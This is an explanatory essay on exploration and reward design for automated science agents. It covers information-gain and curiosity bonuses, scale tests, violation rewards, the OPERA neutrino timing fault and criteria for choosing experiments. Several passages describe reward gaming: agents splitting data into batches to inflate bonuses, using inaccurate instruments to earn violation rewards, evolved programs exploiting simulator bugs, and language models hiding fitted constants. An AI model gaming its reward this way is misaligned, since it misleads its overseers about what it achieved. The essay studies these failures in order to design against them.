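By definition, information gain does not reward the fan's noise, since both rules predict the same scatter in front of it. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type fall to zero as the agent becomes certain about its surroundings. They credit VIME, a 2016 method, with first using one to train a neural-network agent. To calculate information gain, the agent needs a probability for every model it considers possible, and nobody can calculate these exactly for neural networks. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same data and use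 their disagreement to measure ignorance. After enough swings with the fan on, the networks all predict the same average and the disagreement shrinks.

### An alarm that may never ring

When an agent with an exploration bonus explores badly, it is hard to tell whether the bonus was wrong or the learning algorithm was weak. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rule out a weak algorithm by assuming that the agent maximizes its bonus perfectly. They then ask whether the agent gathers the best evidence available.

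Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent first makes an irreversible choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it doesn't get this information, but each button press makes the display show a digit determined by the button and a color determined by a fair coin. The agent already knows this rule, so it can't learn anything from the display. In either mode, display readings alternate with readings that show whether the alarm is ringing. Beforehand, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to the shortest delay, 1/8 to the next shortest, and so on.

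To compare two agents, the paper asks whether someone who holds the first agent's records could use them to forge the second agent's records. The forger may toss coins and may wait as long as necessary for more data, but must follow one recipe whatever the truth about the alarm. The remaining error, called the deficiency, is

δ = min over recipes, max over worlds, of the distance between forged and genuine records

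where a "world" is one possible truth about the alarm and the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam developed this way of comparing experiments in the 1950s and 1960s.

A forger with the inspecting agent's records can perfectly forge the playing agent's records by copying the alarm readings, working out the digits from the buttons the playing agent would have pressed, and tossing a coin for each color. A forger with only the playing agent's records can't do the same for the inspecting agent's. If the alarm has been silent for a thousand readings, it might never ring or it might ring on the next reading, and an inspection would have given opposite answers in the two cases. The forger can only guess the answer, so the deficiency is 1/2 however long the records run. For an agent that inspects with probability *s*, the deficiency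 is (1 − *s*)/2. Playing is therefore strictly worse than inspecting as exploration, and a good bonus should lead the agent to inspect.

### Bonuses that skip the inspection

The count bonus in this example depends on how often the agent has seen each of four possible observations. After an inspection, every observation is a zero except possibly the opening report and a single ring, so the total bonus over *H* steps is at most 2√*H* + 2, or 18 for 64 steps. Playing produces more varied observations and guarantees a total of at least 2√(2*H* − 4) − 4, or about 18.3 for 64 steps. An agent that maximizes this bonus therefore skips the inspection at every horizon of 64 steps or more, and possibly at some shorter ones. If the bonus is summed over infinitely many steps, the total is infinite whatever the agent does, so it no longer separates good exploration from bad.

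The predictive surprise bonus is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to the observation. In play mode each color is a fair coin toss, so every display reading gives a bonus of one bit. After an inspection the display gives no bonus. An agent with this bonus plays under every discount factor (the number below 1 that a designer uses to shrink each later reward), so making the agent more patient does not help. The attraction to noise was already known, but Viteri and colleagues show that no policy maximizing the bonus ever inspects.

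Empowerment gives the same result for a different reason. The active display is worth one bit because the agent can choose its digit, and a dark display is worth zero. The agent therefore gives up the inspection to keep the button working, even though it already knows exactly what the button does.

The paper finds, in separate small examples, that three bonuses for varied states or behavior fail in similar ways. One rewards the agent for spreading its time evenly over the possible states. In its example, the agent could run a test that reveals an unknown fact, but it moves to a randomly chosen state and stays there instead.

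Information gain does better. An agent with this bonus inspects at every finite horizon and under every discount factor. So does an agent paid the Brier gain, the sum of the squared changes in its probabilities:

bonus = Σ (*p*_new − *p*_old)²

Without a horizon or a discount, however, both preferences disappear. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and eventually resolves all of it if it plays. After ten readings without a ring, it puts the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, and each further silent reading roughly halves that chance. Every policy therefore collects 2 bits in total, or 2/3 in Brier gain, so the total gives the agent no reason to inspect.

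How much this matters depends on whether one judges by the worst case. The deficiency stays at 1/2 only because some possible alarm always lies beyond the end of the records. On average, under the agent's own probabilities, playing eventually teaches it nearly everything that inspecting would have, so a designer who trusts those probabilities can regard the tie as harmless. The failures of counting, surprise and empowerment are more serious, because those agents would still have played if playing had also disconnected the alarm, and they would then have learned nothing.

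### Three bits in installments

Some bonuses pay for how far the agent's beliefs move at each step. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed two of them in 2013:

absolute movement = Σ |*p*_new − *p*_old|

Hellinger movement = Σ (√*p*_new − √*p*_old)²

On the alarm machine, agents with either bonus inspect, even without a discount. Viteri and colleagues then try a case with sixteen equally likely worlds, distinguished by four yes-or-no facts (four bits). One opening action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time.

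| Bonus | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute measure is the easiest to check. When the agent learns one bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the other half double, so the changes add up to 1. Three such steps earn 3. When the agent learns everything at once, one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, so the changes add up to 15/8. No single step can earn more than 2, however much the agent learns from it, so many small steps earn more than one large one. The Hellinger measure has the same limit of 2 per step.

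Information gain and Brier gain avoid this because, on average, their steps add up to the difference between the agent's final and initial states of belief, whatever route it took. An agent rewarded for absolute movement in its beliefs would gain by reading a report one page at a time, and would choose a shorter report over a complete one if only the shorter one came in pages. A discovery agent that divides its own experiments into steps could easily game such a bonus by releasing the same data to itself in smaller batches.

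The paper also examines compression progress, Schmidhuber's later version of learning progress, which rewards the agent for finding shorter descriptions of its data. Its example is a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world, and the other shows the result of a single coin toss. Afterwards the machine repeats whatever bit came up first. Averaged over the possible worlds, the two buttons produce data that look alike, so a compressor without information about which button is which cannot reliably give more reward for the useful one. For any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that pressing the useless one is among the best policies. The result leaves open how a compressor would do if given the set of possible worlds.

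### When information gain is enough

The alarm needed infinitely many possible delays. With a finite number of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and Brier gain never tie a better explorer with a worse one. Let Ψ be a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's probabilities, meaning that its value at a mixture of two different beliefs is always below the same mixture of its values. The total bonus is

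*J* = limit of expected Ψ(beliefs after *t* steps) − Ψ(initial beliefs)

Setting Ψ = Σ *p* log₂ *p* gives information gain, and Ψ = Σ *p*² gives Brier gain. The theorem assumes finitely many worlds, actions and observations, and an initial probability above zero for every world. Under these assumptions, a policy that is strictly better than another by the forgery test has a strictly higher total bonus. If some available policy can reproduce the records of every other policy, only policies that can do this maximize the bonus. The theorem does not assume that the agent can ever find out which world is true.

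Having finitely many worlds matters because a bound on the average error then also bounds the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability *a* and the average error is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/*a*. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability to divide by. If the alarm machine could delay at most a thousand readings, an agent that only watched for a thousand readings would know the answer as surely as one that inspected, and a tie between them would be correct.

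Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that ranks every strict improvement correctly, even with infinitely many worlds. It sums the forgery errors over an infinite list of possible experiments, and they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. In a planning study with 22 small sets of worlds, they used a related score that can be computed to choose three-step policies. These policies beat those chosen using Brier gain in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. The researchers designed that comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier test with criteria fixed in advance produced no wins over Brier gain.

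All these results describe perfect optimization in synthetic worlds whose rules the researchers wrote, and no agent learned from experience. A trained agent may not reach the maximum of its bonus, which could help or hurt, and it may collect useful evidence along the way. The failures are still evidence against the bonuses, because further training should push an agent towards the maximum. The positive theorem is less informative about real laboratories, where the list of possible worlds may omit the true one.

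### Do language-model agents explore?

All five bonuses were meant for agents that keep learning as they act, but most agents built on language models keep the same weights throughout a task. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents "explore stochastically", meaning that the software varies how it samples from the language model but never updates a model of the world. Raising the temperature makes each word choice more random. Drawing many answers and keeping the best, or searching a tree of reasoning steps, also changes only the sampling. Retrieving documents changes the model's input. None of these methods changes the function that predicts the next word from a text.

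Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and the paper asks the field to use the word "curious" in the sense of the tradition he helped to found. An agent would have to meet four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended work:

- it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting its own output;
- its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes there;
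- it chooses actions where it expects its predictions to improve;
- the improvement outlasts the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once;
- in open-ended work, it decides for itself what to investigate.

The first condition rules out several methods that their designers call curious. One, from 2025, rewards a language model for the perplexity of its own responses, which is high when the model writes text to which it assigns low probability. This is a prediction-error bonus in which the model generates the noise itself, so it can increase its reward by writing oddly. Voyager, an agent that collects reusable pieces of code, stores what it learns but has no component that predicts what the environment will do and checks the prediction. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist search widely, but within problems that people set.

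A model does learn during a task from the text that accumulates in its context. Its predictions become more accurate as it reads more results, and some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning in context can satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that it doesn't make the agent choose experiments for what it would learn from them, and that what the agent has learned is lost when the text drops out of the context window.

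The point about choosing experiments is the stronger one, because an agent can get around the limit of the window by keeping notes, as long as it uses them to make its next predictions. The paper also claims that no change of prompt can fix either failure, but its own favorable example, WorldLLM, seems to count against this. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and chooses actions by how well the hypotheses predict, without changing the model's weights. In that system, prediction error worked better as a bonus than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. A bonus designed to avoid rewarding noise can evidently do more harm than good in an environment with little noise.

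The paper makes a conceptual argument and includes no experiment, but it proposes tests that could settle whether the argument holds for a given agent. The test for the third condition is to offer the agent actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative ones, and whether that preference disappears when the exploration signal is switched off. The test for the fourth is to clear the context but keep the notes, and see whether the predictions stay accurate.

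### Guidance borrowed from software testing

Most automated research systems receive one score at the end and use it both to steer the search and to declare success. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends copying fuzz testing instead, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds altered inputs to software to find bugs. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reached. It keeps the inputs that reached new branches and alters them further. This record, called coverage, guides the search, and a separate check decides whether a bug exists.

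Coverage describes what the program did with an input, without estimating how close that input came to a bug. The researchers think open-ended research needs this kind of signal because nobody can model in advance what a discovery will look like. Their proposal differs from full information gain, which requires explicit hypotheses and a probability for every result. Their signal should be simple enough to compute after every experiment, correlate with real progress, and be hard to game when a search maximizes it. They cite the noisy television as a failure of the last requirement. Coverage is also an imperfect guide, since the fuzzer that reaches the most code does not always find the most bugs.

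The researchers tried the idea on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which an agent experiments on a simulated world and submits the law it thinks governs that world. A hidden test grades the law's predictions, and a judge grades the explanation. In 31 archived runs by agents built on leading models, they found two patterns of failure. One agent submitted a law that missed the agent's own data by 3.7 standard deviations. Another submitted a law with the wrong force that still fitted everything the agent had measured, because it had experimented only under mild conditions where the right and wrong laws agree.

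The agent then saw two readings after each experiment. "Surprise" was the gap between the current law and all the data so far, divided by the measurement noise. The "envelope" was the range of values the agent had tried for each setting. The pendulum shows why the agent needs both. An agent that has fitted rule A to small swings sees no surprise, but the envelope shows that it has only tried swings from 0 to 10 degrees.

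In a world with three hidden species of particle, the agent without the readings fitted twelve laws, but its error never fell to even twenty times the noise. Its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the readings, the agent noticed in the fourth round that its fit was far too poor for more data of the same kind to help, and it began to test whether the species differed. Its final error was about twice the noise, and it identified the three species and their correct ratio, scoring 1.0. When the readings were at the top of the prompt, the agent never mentioned them in an entire run, so the researchers required it to acknowledge them before each action.

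That is one comparison between two runs, and He and colleagues offer it only as proof that the approach can work. The two readings are similar to the older bonuses, since the envelope resembles a visit count and surprise is a prediction error. Dividing by the noise keeps the fan from inflating surprise, provided the agent measures the noise honestly. But the agent was only shown the readings, not rewarded for them, so the experiment did not test whether they resist gaming. An agent rewarded for a wider envelope could vary the color of the pendulum's weight or the hour of the day without ever releasing the pendulum from a larger angle.

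## Should the agent be rewarded for testing rules at new scales, or for finding violations?

A designer can limit the exploration bonus to scale tests, which check a rule at a size, speed, energy or other magnitude outside the range of existing data. This scale bonus rewards the agent for running the test, whatever the result. A violation reward goes to the agent only if it finds a boundary violation, which is a measurement that contradicts an accepted rule or falls outside the limits the rule sets.

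For an agent that believes rule A, both rewards encourage releasing the pendulum at 90 degrees, where the period is 0.36 s longer than the rule predicts. If the agent already believes rule B, which is correct, it still receives the scale bonus for its first swing at 90 degrees. But it receives the violation reward only if a measurement disagrees with rule B, so it can get more reward by using an inaccurate stopwatch.

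### Rules that hold over a range

Many well-tested rules turned out to be approximations that hold only over a limited range. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is wrong by less than one part in 10,000 at 1% of the speed of light, but at 90% the true energy is about 3.2 times the formula's value. The ideal gas law predicts the volume of nitrogen at ordinary pressure to better than 0.1%, but at 1,000 atmospheres the actual volume is roughly twice the prediction.

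One rough measurement outside the range already tested can replace many careful ones inside it. The agent would need about 860 swings at 5 degrees to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the pendulum's two rules, but only one at 90 degrees.

Most rules don't fail at the next scale, though. Physicists have tested the inverse-square law of gravity from less than a tenth of a millimeter up to the size of the solar system, and it has held, apart from small corrections from general relativity.

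### Learning where a rule applies

An agent can treat the conditions where a rule applies as part of the rule. In *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, Wu and Tegmark (2018) define a theory as a pair (*f*, *c*), where the function *f* predicts the next observation and the classifier *c* estimates whether *f* applies to the current situation. Their agent watched a ball move through simulated worlds with different forces in different regions, such as gravity in one corner and a spring-like pull in another. It received only the ball's positions and had to work out the laws and the borders between regions.

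The agent trains *M* theories at once. For each data point, the quantity it minimizes is the harmonic mean of their errors:

loss = *M* / (1/*e*₁ + 1/*e*₂ + … + 1/*e*_M)

If two theories have errors of 0.01 and 1, their combined loss is about 0.02. Halving the smaller error halves the loss, while halving the larger one barely changes it. Each theory therefore improves mostly where it already predicts best, so the theories specialize in different regions. To shorten its descriptions, the agent also tries replacing a fitted value like 1.4999917 with 3/2.

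By a strict criterion, the agent solved 92.5% of 40 worlds, and an ordinary network of similar size solved none. A double pendulum moving through two electric fields was harder. No version of the agent solved it exactly, but a version with no earlier experience typically assigned about 91% of the points to the right field, compared with 77% for the ordinary network.

In these worlds the ball crossed the borders itself, so the classifier had examples from both sides and learned where one observed law gives way to another. An agent with data only from small pendulum swings would have no evidence for placing a border anywhere. Bian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Law Ecology*, estimate how many mechanisms are at work before fitting any equation, and report errors 67–72% lower than single-equation methods in engineering applications. Their count also depends on the mechanisms having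 left some trace in the data, so both methods still need measurements at new scales.

### How well do discovered laws extrapolate?

Researchers who evaluate equation-discovery software increasingly agree that accuracy inside the training range is a poor test. *ERBench* (2026) makes this argument about symbolic regression. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) reports that the conditions that produce the data strongly affect whether an algorithm recovers the equation, even when the equation stays the same. It also offers a way to check whether a dataset can separate the candidate terms, which takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the true equation.

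*On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026), which deals with equations for quantities that vary in space and time, calls extrapolation the stricter test but notes that real applications often lack observations beyond the measured range. It mentions one workaround, training a substitute model to generate data for new conditions. This can't replace a scale test, because a substitute trained on the old range is also extrapolating.

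The most recent evidence comes from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave fourteen language models 118 problems from active research and tested their formulas on held-out data, sometimes at input values beyond the training range. On the paper's scale, the best published formula scores 50% and a perfect predictor scores 100%. GPT-6 averaged 51% and GPT-5.5 just over 50%, while the other twelve models did worse than the published formulas.

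A separate score measured whether each formula met scientific requirements taken from the source papers. When two models' formulas differed in fit on the same problem, the better-fitting one also scored higher on validity in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties in validity as half. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. The 53.6% figure combines extrapolation with easier held-out tests, so fit at new scales may be a better guide than it suggests. But a designer shouldn't assume a formula is sound because it predicted a few points beyond the old range.

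AI developers extrapolate from small training runs by fitting "scaling laws" that predict how larger ones will perform. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, collected more than 5,000 such experiments into seven tasks and found that existing agents struggled to produce accurate formulas. They then built an agent that evolves the formula and its fitted numbers together.

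### A simple scale bonus

The simplest formula takes the logarithm of the new magnitude over the largest one tested so far:

bonus = ln(*x* / *x*_max)

After the test, *x* becomes the new *x*_max, and tests inside the old range earn nothing. Each doubling of *x*_max earns ln 2, or about 0.69, whether from 10 degrees to 20 or from 40 to 80. The agent can't raise its total by taking smaller steps. Going from 10 to 30 and then to 90 earns ln(30/10) + ln(90/30) = ln 9, the same as going directly from 10 to 90.

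The bonus depends on which quantity the designer picks. Increasing the pendulum's swing from 10 to 90 degrees earns ln 9, or about 2.2. If the formula used the height of the weight above its lowest point, the same change would take it from 1.5 cm to 1 m and earn 4.2. Heating a sample from 10 to 90 °C also earns 2.2 in degrees Celsius, but only 0.25 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. An agent that can choose the variable can therefore increase its bonus without changing the experiment, so the designer has to fix the variable in advance.

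A more serious problem is that the bonus can reward a useless experiment and remove the reward for a useful one. Releasing the pendulum at 170 degrees earns ln 17, about 2.8, which is more than the swing at 90 degrees earns. But at 170 degrees the string goes slack and the weight falls freely, so the measured time can't test either rule. If the agent tries 170 degrees first, *x*_max rises to 170 and the swing at 90 degrees, which would have distinguished the rules, no longer earns anything.

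One of three helpful repairs is to cap the bonus for a single test. With a cap of 2, releases at 90 and 170 degrees earn the same bonus, so the agent no longer prefers the more extreme release, although it has no reason to avoid it either. The cap also makes tests at intermediate values worthwhile, which helps locate the point where a rule starts to fail.

Another fix is to check that the instrument works at the new scale. A force sensor on the string would read zero during the fall, showing that the string was slack. In general, the agent can use the same apparatus to measure something already known at that scale. If nothing is known there yet, it needs a second instrument that either works on a different principle or has a range that overlaps with a trusted instrument's.

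The designer can also give the bonus only where the rule makes a prediction. At 170 degrees the string goes slack, which neither rule A nor rule B covers, so the agent would get no bonus there. The rule's assumptions must determine where it applies, not the range of the old data. A classifier like Wu and Tegmark's, trained on swings below 10 degrees, might treat 90 degrees as outside the rule's range, and the agent would then get no bonus for the test the designer wants. If the agent writes the conditions for where a rule applies, it can make them broad to qualify for more bonuses. The designer can discourage this by counting a rule as failed wherever its conditions are met but its prediction is wrong.

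The table compares the plain bonus with the repaired one for an agent that has only timed swings up to 10 degrees.

| Release angle | Plain bonus | Gap between rules A and B | Bonus with cap and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 0.69 | 0.015 s | 0.69 |
| 45 degrees | 1.50 | 0.080 s | 1.50 |
| 90 degrees | 2.20 | 0.362 s | 2 |
| 170 degrees | 2.83 | no prediction | 0 |

### False alarms

A violation reward needs a definition of disagreement. Suppose the agent receives one unit whenever a measurement differs from the accepted rule at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large no more than 5% of the time. For the pendulum, this is a gap of about 0.02 s. An agent that already knows rule B can keep timing 5-degree swings and collect an average of one unit for every twenty swings.

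Even if the agent tests each rule only once, most of its rewards for finding violations can come from false alarms. Suppose it tests 1,000 accepted rules, of which 10 are false, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a false rule and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a true one. On average, the agent finds 8 of the 10 false rules and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 true ones. Only 8 of its 58 or so rewards, about one in seven, are for real violations.

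A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real failures. The table compares three thresholds on the same 1,000 experiments, assuming bell-shaped errors.

| Threshold | Expected false alarms | Real failures found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Five standard deviations | less than 0.001 | 0.1 |

Particle physicists use a threshold of five standard deviations for claims of discovery. The agent would need more than four times as many measurements of each rule to restore 80% power at that threshold. Collecting them takes much more work but is often possible, so chance errors are manageable.

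### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Stricter thresholds don't help when the equipment is faulty. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that it had timed neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The original abstract of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 ns earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 ns and an estimated systematic error of 7.4 ns. Combined in the usual way, the errors come to about 10 ns, so the early arrival was six standard deviations from zero. If the errors followed a bell curve, chance would produce a gap at least that large about twice in a billion experiments.

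The corrected version of the paper, by Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, explains the error. An 8.3 km optical fiber carried the time signal from the surface to the underground detector. A cable at the end of the fiber was not properly connected, so less light reached the clock's receiver and the signal registered 73.2 ns late. This set the underground clock behind and made the flights look too short. The team also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made flights look up to 74 ns longer, depending on when a neutrino arrived in the clock's cycle. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) carried the first announcement that the two suspected faults had opposite effects on the measured flight time.

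More data would not have exposed the loose cable. The team dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that crossed OPERA and then a neighboring detector 160 m away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008, stayed constant, and jumped back in December 2011. The fault was therefore present throughout the measurement. Comparing day with night, or summer with other seasons, can't reveal a constant error either. A repeat with shorter neutrino pulses in late 2011 at first gave the same early arrival, because it used the same timing system.

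After corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a statistical error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed of light. *Hope for superluminal neutrinos continues to fade* (Johnston, 2012) reported that ICARUS, a separate experiment at Gran Sasso, also found no faster-than-light neutrinos over the same route. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* states that by June 2012, four experiments at the laboratory had made measurements consistent with the speed of light.

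Suppose that before the experiment there was a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos travel this much faster than light, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the timing system had an undetected error of this size. Both explanations predict the same early arrival, so after the result the undetected error is still 10,000 times as likely as the violation. Collecting more neutrinos reduces the statistical error but doesn't change this ratio.

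An agent rewarded for finding violations would have earned its reward in September 2011, when the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Checking for the loose cable behind the result could only have lost it that reward. The physicists had reasons to keep looking. Observations of light and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had already limited any difference between their speeds to two parts in a billion, although at much lower neutrino energies. A violation reward gives the agent no motive to keep checking unless finding the fault also earns a reward.

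### Programs that exploited simulated physics

Discovery agents often do their first experiments in simulation, where a programming error can look like a violation of a physical law. For example, a simulated pendulum might use Euler's method, which moves the weight in short steps and assumes that its velocity and acceleration stay constant within each step. For small swings and steps of 0.01 s, the energy grows by about 22% with each full swing. An agent rewarded for finding violations could report that energy isn't conserved. Shortening the steps to 0.001 s reduces the growth to 2%, which exposes the error, because a real pendulum's energy can't depend on the simulation's step size.

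*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolved programs exploited errors of this kind. Digital evolution copies programs with random changes and keeps those that score best. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, his simulator used Euler's method, and some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the accumulated errors propelled them through the water. In a later project, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps, and the software corrected this by pushing them back out, which gave them free energy.

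Two cases resemble gaming a scale bonus. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favored low mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to represent a board that large, ran out of memory and crashed. An agent rewarded for the logarithm of a magnitude would have a direct incentive to try numbers like these.

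Fixing one error in a model may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next search produced low energies by violating a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

The collection's organizers selected its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so it can't show how often such exploits occur. Most involved simple programs that searched without any understanding of the simulator. An agent that can read the simulator's code might find the errors faster, though it could also recognize and report them.

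Recent language models take shortcuts of a different kind. Huang and colleagues rejected formulas that hid extra freedom in lookup tables or large numbers of fitted constants. The share of submissions that failed this check ranged across models from 0% to 9.3%, with GPT-6 at 0.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 9.3%. These models were fitting fixed datasets, so the failures involved disguised curve-fitting, not errors in simulated physics.

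### Why violations are still worth paying for

Despite these problems, a designer has good reason to value violations, because many revisions of theory start with one. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. A gap that small would hardly have affected a reward for overall accuracy. Rayleigh and William Ramsay traced the gap to argon, a gas nobody had known was in the air.

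Language models may need an incentive to look for such gaps because they have already learned the textbook formulas. In a second set of tests, Huang and colleagues built simulators from published formulas with new terms added and let the models choose their own measurements. A model scored 50% for recovering only the published formula and 100% for recovering the complete law. GPT-6 averaged 72%, but twelve of the other thirteen models averaged between 42% and 59%. The researchers concluded that models reproduce known laws from memory and struggle to find new structure, though an average near 50% doesn't prove that a model stopped at the published formula.

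*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 324 tasks with altered physical laws, for example with a different exponent in a familiar equation. GPT-5, the best of them, recovered 75.9% of the laws overall and 40.3% in the hardest setting. So even models from 2025 could often find that a familiar law had failed, at least with perfect data. Random measurement errors of only 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%. With more noise, it recovered even fewer laws, although its predictions remained about as accurate.

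NewtonBench can't measure false alarms, because every target law in it differs from the textbook version and an agent that always declared the textbook wrong would be right every time. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control for this. Fourteen of its basic scenes each change one physical law, but the first basic scene is a room with three balls, a decorative tile and ordinary physics. A designer who rewards an agent for finding violations needs many more cases where the right answer is that nothing unusual happens.

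### Equal pay for limits and failures

A better design gives the same reward for confirming that a rule still holds at a new scale, to a stated precision, as for confirming that it fails there. Either result counts as confirmed once an independent measurement has reproduced it. The reward can be the repaired scale bonus, so a 90-degree swing earns 2 whether it refutes rule A or extends the tested range of rule B.

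Under this scheme, the OPERA agent would have no reason to protect the 60 ns result. The corrected measurement limits any difference between the speeds of neutrinos and light to a few parts in a million, while earlier measurements at comparable energies had reached only a few parts in 100,000. That makes it a useful limit, so the agent would earn as much for it as for a real violation. The agent would earn nothing for the false result, because ICARUS did not reproduce it.

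A real violation of relativity is worth far more than another confirmed limit. Equal rewards don't reflect that difference, but they give the agent no reason to prefer one answer. A designer could add a premium for violations, but the agent would then gain from every fault that looks like a violation and survives confirmation. The size of the premium should therefore depend on how reliably the confirmation procedure catches such faults. With equal rewards, the agent can still look where it expects a rule to break, as long as it tests the rule at a new scale.

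Equal rewards, however, let an agent cheat by confirming a limit with measurements too imprecise to reveal a failure. Suppose it switches on the fan that scatters the timings by half a second and then times one swing at 90 degrees. The reading will probably be consistent with rule A, even though the rule is wrong by 0.36 s. A second sloppy measurement will probably agree, so independent repetition doesn't solve this. The designer has to set the smallest failure that matters before the test and reward a limit only if the experiment had, say, an 80% chance of detecting a failure of that size. To have that chance of detecting a 0.36 s gap at the 5% level, the agent would have to time 15 swings with the fan on, but only one with it off.

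## How can a reward favour experiments that tell rival hypotheses apart?

A scale bonus rewards the agent for releasing the pendulum at 90 degrees because nobody has timed a swing that large. A single timing at 90 degrees can also decide between rule A, which predicts a period of 2.006 s, and rule B, which predicts 2.368 s. A distinction test is an experiment that the agent chooses because rival hypotheses predict different results for it. To reward such tests, a designer needs a measure of how far the predictions differ, and statisticians have disagreed since the 1960s about which measure is right.

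### From squared differences to mutual information

Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, trace what may be the earliest criterion to a 1965 paper by Hunter and Reiner. The experimenter fits both rules to the existing data and then picks the setting where the squared difference between their predictions is largest:

(*f*_A − *f*_B)²

With more than two rivals, the score adds the squared differences over all pairs. For the pendulum, it is about 0.0000009 s² at 5 degrees and 0.131 s² at 90 degrees, so it favours the large swing. Engineers still use the score because it is simple.

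The formula leaves out measurement error. If the agent switches on the fan that scatters its timings by half a second, the score at 90 degrees stays at 0.131 s², although one timing can no longer separate two predictions 0.36 s apart. That score is about 550 times the score for a 20-degree swing with the fan off, even though the 20-degree swing would be a better test.

Box and Hill proposed a remedy in 1967. They compare the difference between the predictions with the uncertainty in each. For two rules with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, the score is

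*p*_A *p*_B × [σ_A²/σ_B² + σ_B²/σ_A² − 2 + (*f*_A − *f*_B)² × (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)]

Each σ² combines the measurement error with the uncertainty in the rule's fitted constants. If the agent fits a constant to only a few noisy timings, σ² is larger and the same gap gives a lower score. The fan now lowers the score at 90 degrees from about 650 to 0.26, well below the 1.2 for a 20-degree swing in calm air.

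Box and Hill derived their score as an upper bound on the expected fall in entropy. Meeter and colleagues remarked in 1970 that it seemed strange to maximize an upper bound on the gain when one could maximize the lower bound. The pendulum example shows how far the upper bound can exceed the possible gain. With two rules at even odds, no experiment can reduce the entropy by more than 0.69 nats, or one bit, yet the score rises from 32 for a 45-degree swing to about 650 for a 90-degree swing. Both swings settle the question almost completely, so the extra 600 or so points reward the agent for choosing a more extreme swing.

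A different problem is that a rival may be able to adjust its constants after seeing the new result. Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975 by letting it do so in advance. Their T-optimality criterion, which Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, define in detail, treats one rule as true and lets the other fit the proposed experiments as well as it can:

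*T* = min over θ of Σ *w*ᵢ [*f*₁(*x*ᵢ) − *f*₂(*x*ᵢ, θ)]²

Here *x*ᵢ are the proposed settings, *w*ᵢ is the share of measurements made at each, and θ stands for the rival's constants. The best plan has the largest *T*.

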